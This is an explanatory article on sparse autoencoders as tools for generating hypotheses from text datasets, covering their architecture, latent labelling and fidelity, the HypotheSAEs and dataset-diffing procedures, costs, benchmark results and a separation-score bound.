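# Sparse autoencoders as tools for generating hypotheses and analysing text datasets

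## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents are read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal representation of a text as a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Many of the nonzero values correspond to a property a person can name, such as a mention of food poisoning or a question addressed to the reader. Researchers first trained SAEs on language models to study the models themselves. More recently, some have used SAEs to study texts, by finding how two collections of documents differ or which properties of a text are associated with an outcome such as a click or a star rating.

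The website Upworthy, for example, tested its headlines by showing each visitor one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random, and counting the clicks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the most and least clicked headlines from each test to find properties that distinguished the winners. One property found using an SAE was a reference to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, headlines with this property averaged 0.16 higher than those without it. Researchers call this difference the separation score.

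An analyst who already suspected that surprise mattered would not have needed an SAE, because they could have had a language model mark every headline for surprise and then compared the averages. Forming that suspicion is the hard part. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a concept (a property of a text that can be stated in words) "unknown" when the researcher cannot say beforehand that it is the answer to the question, however familiar it looks afterwards. Surprise is a familiar concept, but it was unknown in this sense because nobody had hypothesised that it goes with clicks.

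### Why the original numbers are hard to read

Software that compares texts by meaning usually begins with a text embedding, a single vector that represents a whole text. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a headline into 1,536 numbers. The vector is dense, meaning that almost every entry is nonzero for every text. The entries contain enough information for a regression to predict clicks better than chance. But the regression doesn't explain why a headline gets clicks, because no single entry has a meaning that anyone could put into words.

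The neurons inside a language model, the individual values that its layers compute, have the same defect. They are often polysemantic, meaning that they fire on seemingly unrelated inputs (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its values, rather than as a single value. The superposition hypothesis holds that a model uses more such directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) explains that, if both hold, the latents of an SAE can serve as an overcomplete basis, a set of directions more numerous than the dimensions, for the concepts a model uses to predict the next word. Neither hypothesis is settled, but this matters less for text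 analysis because one can test directly whether a given latent follows a nameable concept.

### The architecture

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a list of values, the latents, and a decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the input. The classic use is compression, with far fewer latents than input values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have more latents than input values, but only a few can be active, meaning above zero, for any one input. Peng and colleagues explain the intuition behind this by pointing out that a dataset spans many concepts but a single sentence contains very few.

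For an input vector x, a common form of the SAE computes

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where z is the list of latents, x̂ is the reconstruction, E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small, on average over many inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between input and output. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of all latents multiplied by a constant λ. Every active latent adds to this penalty, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

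The other common design drops the penalty and builds the sparsity into the encoder:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), with L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets all the others to zero.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a headline about a shocking video has the embedding x = (1.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2), and an SAE has six latents, K = 2 and offsets of zero. Each latent has a direction, which is its column in D. In this toy SAE, the encoder multiplies the embedding by that direction entry by entry and adds up the products. For the surprise latent, the sum is 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 1.2.

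| Latent | Concept | Direction | Before TopK | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks the reader a question | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | mentions surprise or shock | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | mentions politics | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | mentions the environment | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | mentions a video | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
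| 6 | focuses on a woman | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.2 times the surprise direction to 0.8 times the video direction and gets (1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2). The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The sparse list gives surprise and video separate values, whereas each of the embedding's four entries blended the two and could not be read alone.

A drawback of the L1 penalty is that it makes active latents too small. In the same example, with λ = 0.1, the penalty on the two active latents is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. Lowering the surprise latent from 1.2 to 1.15 raises the reconstruction error by only 0.0025 but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes the latent below its correct value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, list this shrinkage among their reasons for using TopK. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of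 active latents directly, and in their experiments it gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity. Another problem in training is that some latents die, meaning they stop activating altogether. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by setting the encoder's initial weights to the transpose of the decoder's and by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

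Peng and colleagues trace SAEs to work on images in the early 2010s, where the latents picked out features such as edges. In 2023 researchers applied SAEs to small language models and found latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. By 2024 Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Anthropic had found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that could make a chatbot mention the bridge in every answer. All of this work aimed at mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model computes its output. Also in 2024, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of whole passages, an approach that Movva and colleagues took up.

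### Labels and fidelity

A low reconstruction error does not make latents meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, yet reveal no structure. To find out whether a latent is meaningful, one has to look at the texts that activate it.

One latent that Movva and colleagues found in the Upworthy data is active on "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest" and "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?" The only word the two headlines share is "the", but a reader quickly sees that both are about protests or acts of dissent. An SAE has too many latents for people to interpret by hand, so a language model does it. The model receives some texts that activate the latent and some that activate it weakly or not at all, and writes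 a short description, called a label, of what the active ones share.

The choice of examples affects the label. Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten texts from the top tenth of a latent's positive values and ten from the bottom tenth. Other researchers use texts on which the latent is zero as the contrast, which is how *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method. Examples from the very top of the range tend to produce labels that are too narrow. Movva and colleagues warn that on a small set of Wikipedia articles, a latent for European leaders in general could be given a label about Napoleon. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same tendency in larger SAEs, where labels scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations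 rather than only the top.

A label is a guess, and its fidelity is how well it predicts when its latent is active. To measure fidelity, a second language model, the LLM judge, reads new texts and marks those that contain the concept stated in the label. Precision is the share of marked texts on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of the latent's active texts that the judge marked. A label that is too broad has good recall but poor precision. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scored high on an older measure that depended mostly on recall.

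The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), guards against this because it is high only when both are high. Movva and colleagues wrote three candidate labels for each latent, computed each label's F1 on 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and kept the best. On a sample split half and half, a useless label that fits every text still has an F1 of 0.67, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. When the team wrote ten labels for each of 20 latents from an SAE trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best label and 0.53 for the worst, so the worst labels typically scored lower than a label that fits every text.

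This difference also affects the findings. For one of the 20 latents, the best label was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds", and the worst was a vague phrase about the restaurant trying to address a problem or complaint. On new reviews, the billing label accounted for 10% of the variation in star ratings, while the vague one accounted for 0.3%, indistinguishable from zero. An analyst using the vague label would have wrongly dismissed the latent as unrelated to ratings.

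Work on larger SAEs often reports two related scores, which *Group-SAE* (2024) defines. In detection, the judge picks out whole passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it picks out the tokens that do, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing and called these typical. In the tests of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, an untrained SAE with random weights scored about 0.55 on both. So training makes latents much easier to describe, but a judge using a typical label still gets about a quarter of cases wrong. A later section covers wrong labels and latents that change from one training run to the next.

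### Two places to attach an SAE

An analyst can train an SAE on text embeddings of the dataset under study. The SAE then converts each text's embedding into one sparse list of latent activations. Such SAEs can be small because they need to cover only one domain. Movva and colleagues used 32 latents with 4 active per text for a set of Wikipedia articles, 1,024 with 32 active for Yelp reviews, and 4,096 with 32 active for speeches in the US Congress. The total number of latents and the number active per text control how specific the concepts are. In an illustration from the same paper, an SAE with 16 latents might have a single latent for any mention of price, while an SAE with 32 might have separate latents for high and low prices. If these settings are very large, some latents may duplicate each other or be impossible to interpret.

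The alternative is to pass the texts through a reader model, a language model used only for its hidden states, the intermediate vectors it computes for each token. The reader need not have written the texts, so the same reader and SAE can be used for any collection. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. Their SAE had 65,536 latents, 61,521 of them already labelled, and the company Goodfire had trained it on the model's 50th layer using a million chatbot conversations. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a forum post on the same project, suggests thinking of the latents as "tags" attached to each text.

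This method gives a sparse list of latent values for every token, but an analyst usually wants one list per text. Jiang and colleagues take each latent's highest value on any token, which is called max-pooling, and call the result an SAE embedding. If a latent for sarcasm reads 0, 0, 3.1, 0 and 0.4 on five tokens, its entry in the embedding is 3.1. A single sarcastic phrase can therefore produce a high entry even in a long answer, whereas averaging over hundreds of tokens would bring the value down to almost zero. However, the entry doesn't show whether the answer was sarcastic once or throughout.

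Jiang and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary text embedding holds the same information as the latents. They trained classifiers on 10,000 chatbot responses to predict, from a response's dense embedding, whether each latent was active. Some latents were harder to predict than others that were equally common, but their labels were not clearly worse. These harder latents tended to be either very generic or very specific. That fits the idea that a single dense vector loses some details that max-pooling keeps, though the team treats it as a qualitative impression.

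The choice between the two is mostly a trade-off between fit to the dataset and breadth of concepts. An SAE trained on one's own embeddings learns distinctions that matter in that dataset, but it needs enough texts, and its latents start out unlabelled. A ready-made SAE on a reader model can be used immediately, even on a small collection, but it can only find concepts it learned from its own training data.

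### Statistical terms

A handful of terms from statistics recur in the experiments.

- **Held-out data** are texts that the researcher sets aside during discovery and uses only to test the results. Movva and colleagues kept back 4,400 of their roughly 14,000 headline pairs.
- **Lasso** is a regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients, like the penalty on latents in the SAE loss. It sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the latents that keep a nonzero coefficient are the selected ones.
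- **AUC** is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Taken alone, the surprise hypothesis reached 0.56 on Upworthy headlines: a real signal, but a weak predictor of any single contest.
- **F1**, used above to score labels, also measures how closely a discovered concept matches a known answer.
- **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of hypotheses tested, because a researcher who tests many will find some that pass by luck. With 20 hypotheses the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025.

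## From a collection of texts to a testable hypothesis, step by step

HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, starts with texts that each have a recorded outcome and searches for concepts that predict that outcome. Jiang and colleagues start with two or more collections of texts and search for concepts that are more common in one of them. Both methods use latents for the search, then use an LLM judge to test the resulting natural-language hypotheses.

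### HypotheSAEs: what predicts an outcome

Movva and colleagues used speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007 as one of their datasets, with the speaker's party as the outcome. They cut each speech into chunks of ten sentences and kept at most the first five chunks, so that long speeches would not dominate. This gave 114,000 chunks for training, 16,000 for choosing settings (the validation data) and 12,000 held out for the final test. They put all chunks of a speech in the same group so that the final test would not include parts of speeches that the search had already used.

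*HypotheSAEs*, the software guide by Movva, Peng and colleagues, recommends splitting other long documents into chunks of 250 to 500 words and giving each chunk the outcome of the whole document. It also suggests first fitting a simple linear regression from the embeddings to the outcome. If the regression predicts nothing on new texts, the SAE will probably find nothing either.

The analyst next embeds the chunks and trains a TopK SAE on the embeddings. Training does not use the outcome, so the latents describe how the texts vary in general, and the analyst could reuse them for a different outcome. The SAE produces a table Z with one row per text and one column per latent, here 114,000 rows by 4,096 columns.

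A lasso then selects the latents that predict the outcome. For a numerical outcome such as a star rating, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where N is the number of texts, y is the list of outcomes and β has one coefficient per latent. For a yes-or-no outcome such as party, a logistic loss replaces the squared error. (For pairs of texts, such as two headlines for one article, the input is the difference between their latents.)

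The analyst chooses the number of hypotheses to generate, H, and a binary search finds the penalty λ that leaves exactly H nonzero coefficients. Suppose H is 20, λ = 0.01 leaves 64 latents, and λ = 0.02 leaves 9. The search tries the midpoint, 0.015, which leaves 27. That is too many, so it next tries 0.0175, halfway between 0.015 and 0.02, and stops if that leaves 20.

As alternatives to lasso, Movva and colleagues offer selection by each latent's correlation with the outcome, which is faster, or by its separation score, which favours large effects even when they are rare. Lasso handles overlapping latents better. If five latents all track rude staff, ranking by correlation may return all five, whereas lasso tends to drop those that add little to the others. The guide gives correlation as the default in one place and separation score in another, so anyone repeating an analysis should set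 the method explicitly. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* points out that the selection step accepts any statistical model, including one that adjusts for other variables.

GPT-4o then writes three candidate labels for each selected latent, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini judges them, and the label with the highest F1 is kept. When Movva and colleagues tested alternatives on Yelp reviews, writing one candidate instead of three lowered the average F1 by 0.04, while writing five raised it by only 0.01. Showing GPT-4o the texts as one sorted list with activation values, instead of as two groups, lowered F1 by 0.06.

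This F1 measures how well a label separates texts that activate the latent strongly from texts that activate it weakly. A high score therefore doesn't show how often the label fits texts on which the latent is inactive, which are usually the great majority. The current software uses inactive texts instead of weakly active ones, so its F1 values are not comparable with those in the paper.

Finally, the judge reads the held-out texts and marks whether each label applies to each text. For the speeches, this takes 12,000 × 20 = 240,000 yes-or-no judgements. A regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 columns of marks, and a hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests. Because all the hypotheses are in one regression, two that apply to the same texts are each less likely to be significant. One significant hypothesis was that Democrats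 more often criticise tax breaks for the wealthy. The share of Republican speakers was 44 percentage points lower among chunks with this criticism than among the rest.

### The reader-model procedure: how collections differ

Jiang and colleagues call their procedure dataset diffing. They used it mainly to compare the answers of different chatbots to the same prompts.

1. Pass every text through the reader model and record the SAE's latents at each token.
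2. Pool the tokens into one SAE embedding per text, then binarise it: an entry becomes 1 if the latent was active anywhere in the text, and 0 otherwise.
3. For each latent, compute the share of texts with a 1 in each collection, and subtract. To compare one target with several other collections, subtract the highest share among the others.
4. Keep the 200 latents with the largest differences, ignoring any difference below 0.03.
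5. Relabel these latents. A language model sees ten texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ten that do not.
6. Have a language model merge overlapping latents into at most ten hypotheses. It receives each latent's new description, an example of each kind and the size of the difference, with an instruction to ignore descriptions that do not fit the marked tokens.
7. Have an LLM judge mark every text for every hypothesis, and compare the shares again.

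Relabelling matters because the ready-made labels came from a different set of texts. The paper is unclear about how many tokens must activate the latent for a text to count in the second step. The main text requires more than one, while the appendix requires at least one.

In an invented example, a latent is active in 300 of 1,000 answers from chatbot A and 120 of 1,000 from chatbot B. The shares are 0.30 and 0.12, so the difference of 0.18 easily passes the threshold. The language model labels the latent "asks the user to clarify the request", and the judge checks whether each of the 2,000 answers does this.

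| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 300 | 120 | 18 points |
| Latent active, judge says yes | 210 | 100 | |
| Latent inactive, judge says yes | 50 | 80 | |
| All answers where judge says yes | 260 | 180 | 8 points |

The corrected difference is less than half the original. Suppose the latent was also active on rhetorical questions, such as "So what does this mean?", and that A uses these far more often. They would account for most of the 90 answers from A in which the latent was active but the judge found no request for clarification. B had only 20 such answers. The judge also found requests for clarification in answers where the latent was inactive, and more of those came from B.

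The difference shrank because the errors fell unevenly on the two collections, which an overall fidelity score such as F1 does not measure. Over both collections together, the label's precision is 310/440 = 0.70 and its recall is 310/420 = 0.74, for a respectable F1 of 0.72.

The last step has a weakness that HypotheSAEs avoids. Jiang and colleagues ran the judge on the same answers they had used to select the latents, and counted a hypothesis as valid if the difference exceeded one percentage point. For a property present in 20% of texts, two independent samples of 1,000 from the same source would typically differ by about 1.8 points by chance. The 8-point difference in the example is well above that, but a hypothesis that barely passes the one-point rule may be noise. An analyst can fix this by setting aside half of the texts before the third step and giving only those to the judge.

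### Why the final test uses the label

A researcher reports a finding as a sentence, and the latent is only a means of arriving at it. In the example, the latent is active 18 points more often in A's answers, but A does not ask for clarification 18 points more often. A test of the latent would confirm the difference in activation but would not check the claim about clarification.

A hypothesis written as a sentence is also easier to use elsewhere, because another researcher can check it on new data without the SAE and an editor can apply it to a headline.

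Searching with latents still makes sense because they take much less compute. One pass through the SAE gives the values of all latents for a text, whereas a judge needs a separate call for each pair of text and concept. Movva and colleagues prove that if a label has high fidelity, its separation score must be close to that of its latent, so a predictive latent with a faithful label gives a predictive hypothesis.

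The judge answers yes or no, so unlike the latent, it doesn't record how strongly a concept is present. It can also misread a text or apply a vague label inconsistently. Jiang and colleagues told their judge to answer no when unsure, which lowers the counts in every collection and could hide subtle differences.

### Choices that change the result

The right number of latents depends on the number of texts. Movva and colleagues suggest 64 latents with 4 active for about 1,000 texts, 256 with 8 active for about 10,000, and 1,024 with 8 active for about 100,000. In the original experiments, they tried several combinations, ran the lasso with each, and kept the one whose H latents best predicted the outcome in the validation data.

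A large SAE may have only narrow latents, such as one for cheap cocktails during happy hour, and none for prices in general. The team therefore trained two SAEs for the headlines, one with 256 latents and one with 32, and used the lasso to select latents from both. The software can also train a Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the embedding from its first 64 latents alone, then from its first 256, and so on. This pushes broad concepts into the early latents, though the team has not tested it thoroughly.

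To find out whether the number of latents was the problem, Movva and colleagues measured predictive performance with the embeddings, all latents, the 20 selected latents, and the judge's marks, and found a different weak point in each dataset.

- **Headlines:** The largest loss, 0.08 in AUC, came between the embeddings and the full set of latents. A larger SAE did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.
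- **Speeches:** The only loss came from cutting 4,096 latents to 20, which suggests that there were more than 20 hypotheses to find.
- **Restaurant reviews:** Most of the loss came in the last step, where the share of the variation in ratings that the predictor explained fell by 0.06. Better labels or a better judge might recover some of it.

The SAE's training corpus limits what the search can find. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that an SAE trained on broad data uses its limited latents on the most common patterns and has few left for specialist ones. It found that when SAEs were trained on medical text, their latents were more specific and more interpretable than a general SAE's medical latents. However, a specialist collection may be too small to train an SAE on. One compromise is a general SAE for text embeddings, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025),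 which has 49,152 latents and was trained on 480 million sections of Wikipedia and web pages. Such an SAE is still biased towards common patterns.

For diffing, pooling by maximum or by sum gives identical results once the values are binarised. Latents are never negative, so a latent's highest value over the tokens is above zero exactly when its sum is. Text length is a bigger concern because a longer text has more tokens on which a latent can be active. If A's answers are longer than B's, many latents will look more common in A.

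When an analyst keeps the numerical values, the pooling method matters. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that for document search, summing worked slightly but consistently better than taking the maximum, probably because the sum also reflects repeated weaker activations. For classification, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that summing and then binarising beat word counts and the model's raw hidden states. In some settings, keeping the numerical values of only the strongest latents at each token did better still.

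A larger reader model helps on some kinds of text. Jiang and colleagues compared SAEs on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both SAEs had 65,536 latents and, as far as the team knew, the same training data. The team relabelled 100 common latents and measured how well each latent's activity matched a judge's marks. The larger reader had a significantly higher median F1 on chatbot answers, which resemble the SAEs' training data, but there was no significant difference on biology abstracts or a general mix of texts.

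The number of latents may matter more than the size of the reader. In a document search test with Google's Gemma 2 models, readers with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters performed about equally with roughly 16,000 latents each, while adding latents improved the results. With roughly 16,000 latents on the smaller model, no latent label mentioned Croatian, so the SAE could not find a pattern that the team had planted in Croatian texts. Analysts can repeat the procedure with the Python package *InterpEmbed*, which works with both Llama readers and saves the latents, so they don't need to run the reader again for later comparisons.

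### What the search costs

Movva and colleagues compared the cost of HypotheSAEs with that of three other methods, each of which had to produce 20 hypotheses about the speeches.

- **BERTopic** is a topic model that clusters text embeddings; the team had a language model label the clusters and used a lasso to select the predictive ones.
- **NLParam** trains a neural network to predict the outcome through a narrow layer, has a language model describe that layer's neurons, and keeps a description only if marking the training texts with it improves the prediction.
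- **HypoGeniC** shows a language model examples with their outcomes, asks it for hypotheses, and requests new ones based on the examples that the current hypotheses get wrong.

The costs below use OpenAI's prices of January 2025.

| Method | Time | Language-model tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18 minutes | 7.4 million | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unscored label per latent | 8 minutes | 0.1 million | $0.15 |
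| BERTopic | 3 minutes | 0.1 million | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 9.6 hours | 72 million | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 15.1 hours | 417 million | $69.92 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more, even though they used only 20,000 of the 114,000 training chunks, because both use a language model to annotate the training texts. HypotheSAEs uses one only to label latents. Most of its $1.29 was spent on scoring three candidate labels per latent. Skipping this step here reduced the number of significant hypotheses only from 15 to 14 out of 20.

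These figures leave out the final test, which costs much more than the HypotheSAEs search. Scoring the labels took 12,000 judgements (20 latents, three labels each, 200 texts per label) and 7.2 million tokens, or about 600 tokens per judgement. At that rate, the 240,000 judgements on held-out speeches would take 144 million tokens and cost about $22. Every method needs this test, which would bring the total to roughly $22 for BERTopic, $23 for HypotheSAEs, $33 for HypoGeniC and $92 for NLParam. HypoGeniC would then cost 1.4 times as much as HypotheSAEs, compared with nine times as much for the search alone. Testing on fewer texts would save money but make weak effects harder to detect.

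Newer models have not changed this pattern. As of May 2026, the software used GPT-5.2 for labels and GPT-5-mini as the judge by default. Movva and colleagues say that generating hypotheses from 20,000 Yelp reviews costs about $0.40, and testing 20 of them on 2,000 held-out reviews costs $3.50. The testing works out at about 9 cents per thousand judgements, close to the estimate for the speeches at January 2025 prices.

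Running every method on a model at a tenth of the price would cut all their costs by about the same factor. NLParam would then cost about $7 and HypoGeniC about $1.10 to run on the speeches, too little to determine the choice of method. Cost would still matter for larger collections. Movva and colleagues estimated that running NLParam or HypoGeniC on 200,000 Yelp reviews would take more than $500 and 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs.

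Jiang and colleagues also diffed datasets by having a language model compare the answers to each prompt and then summarise or cluster the differences. This took about two to eight times as many tokens as using the SAE. The SAE saved the most tokens when they compared many chatbots, because each answer had to pass through the reader only once. But between 50% and 85% of the SAE's tokens went through the 70-billion-parameter reader, so the amount of money saved depends on what that model costs to run.

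## The theoretical case for discovery over detection

HypotheSAEs and dataset diffing both use latents only to search, and leave the final test to an LLM judge. Peng and colleagues argue that search is the right use for SAEs. SAEs have done well at finding concepts the analyst doesn't already know, such as what makes people click on a headline, but have done worse than simple methods when the analyst supplies the concept, for example to find texts that mention dogs or to make a chatbot less sycophantic. Peng and colleagues first made this argument in June 2025, a few months after SAEs performed poorly on two large benchmarks.

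### The negative results

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or tweets that express happiness. They trained ordinary classifiers on a language model's hidden state at the last token of each text, and SAE classifiers on up to 128 latents computed from the same hidden state. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, with and without the SAE classifiers as an option. When SAE classifiers were available, they were chosen for 14 tasks, and the average AUC on new texts fell slightly. Adding them also gave no average gain with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

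SAE classifiers also often did worse than ordinary ones on texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE latents. For detection, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and each method had to tell them from texts without it. For steering, each method had to make a model work the concept into its answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

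| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average hidden state of texts with a concept, subtracts the average hidden state of texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

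Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training prompts. The SAEs did worse than linear classifiers trained directly on the hidden states. In 2025, the team cited this result and parallel work when it announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment".

Later evidence on steering is more favourable to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents by matching them to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts. With the best-matched latents, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours SAEs because the LoRA score was measured on the original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

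### Why the task might matter

Peng and colleagues explain the poor detection results by a loss of information. An SAE computes its latents from the hidden state, so they cannot add information to it, and the imperfect reconstruction shows that some is lost. For steering, the explanation is that developers train chat models to follow instructions, so asking the model for a concept is hard to beat.

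Most of these simple methods cannot be used for discovery because they require the concept in advance. Difference in means needs texts already sorted by the concept, and a prompt has to name it. An SAE offers a list of concepts short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. Peng and colleagues illustrate the need for specific concepts with work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. If the latent had been active for all animals, it would have been hard to tell planning from improvising.

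They also point out that a judge can check a discovered concept without the latent. If a latent is active on only half of the surprising headlines, the hypothesis it suggested about surprise may still be correct, but a detector built from that latent would miss the other half.

Checking is a better explanation than lost information, because losing information does not always hurt a classifier. When there are few training examples, a smaller set of meaningful inputs can help by leaving the classifier less noise to fit. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on scarce and noisy data because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there.

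Bad labels also seem to have contributed to the poor AxBench results. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using 144 labelled examples instead of relying on its label, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to difference in means. Some of that gain may be spurious. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and another model wrote those without it, so a latent that tracked writing style could have scored well in the selection. But Wu and colleagues blame the labels for at least part of the poor result, because automatic labelling tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

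Lost information and bad labels affect discovery as well as detection. On the Upworthy headlines, the latents predicted clicks less well than the embeddings did, and a concept lost in the conversion from embeddings to latents can never become a hypothesis. A bad label can also turn a useful latent into a useless hypothesis. Testing the hypotheses at the end can rule out bad ones, but it can't recover those that were missed.

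### The triangle inequality

Movva and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect that searching with latents will lead to good hypotheses. Let Y be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, and let Ẑ be 1 when the judge finds the label's concept in the text. The separation score of the latent, ignoring its sign, is

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

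where E[Y | Z = 1] is the average outcome of the texts on which the latent is active. S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the label. The result is

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

with an infidelity term

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Z = 0], Pr[Ẑ = 0])

The denominator is the share of texts on which the latent is inactive or the share that the judge leaves unmarked, whichever is smaller. For rare concepts it is close to 1, so δ is roughly the larger of the label's two error rates. Movva and colleagues call the result a triangle inequality because it uses the latent as an intermediate point to bound how far the label can be from the outcome. The inequality also holds in the other direction, so the label's score cannot exceed the latent's by more than δ.

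The proof compares the texts that the judge marks with the texts on which the latent is active. These two groups overlap. Let m be the average outcome in the overlap, u the average for texts marked by mistake, and v the average for active texts that the judge missed. With precision P and recall R,

E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Z = 1] = (P − R)m + (1 − P)u − (1 − R)v

All the averages lie between 0 and 1, so this is largest when u = 1 and v = 0. The maximum is then 1 − min(P, R), reached by setting m to 1 if P exceeds R and to 0 otherwise. The same reasoning with the extremes reversed gives the lower limit.

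The unmarked and inactive texts also overlap. The same mistakes account for the difference between them, but are usually spread over many more texts. If q is the denominator of δ, the average outcomes of these two groups differ by at most (1 − q)/q times the first limit. Adding the two limits gives (1 − min(P, R))/q, which is δ.

### What the bound guarantees

Suppose a label has precision and recall of 0.8 and its latent is inactive on 90% of texts. Then δ = 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. Movva and colleagues found 15 significant hypotheses about headlines, with separation scores between 0.09 and 0.26, and 14 of them scored below 0.22. If a latent's score is also below 0.22, the bound guarantees nothing about its label.

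An invented example with 1,000 headlines shows that the guarantee really can fail this badly.

| | Headlines | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active, judge says yes | 80 | 50 |
| Latent active, judge says no | 20 | 20 |
| Latent inactive, judge says yes | 20 | 0 |
| Latent inactive, judge says no | 880 | 430 |

The latent is active on 100 headlines, of which 70 won, and inactive on 900, of which 430 won. Its separation score is 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22. The judge marked 100 headlines, of which 50 won, and left 900 unmarked, of which 450 won. The label's separation score is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, even though the label agrees with the latent on 96% of headlines.

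A latent that separates headlines by 0.16 is guaranteed a positive score only if its label's precision and recall both exceed 0.86. For a latent at 0.09, both must exceed 0.92. Few labels are that good, and the usual fidelity scores overstate their quality because half of the sampled texts activate the latent strongly. If a judge marks 80% of active texts and 5% of inactive ones, then in a collection of 1,000 texts with 100 active, it marks 80 correctly and 45 by mistake. Precision falls to 0.64 and δ rises to 0.41.

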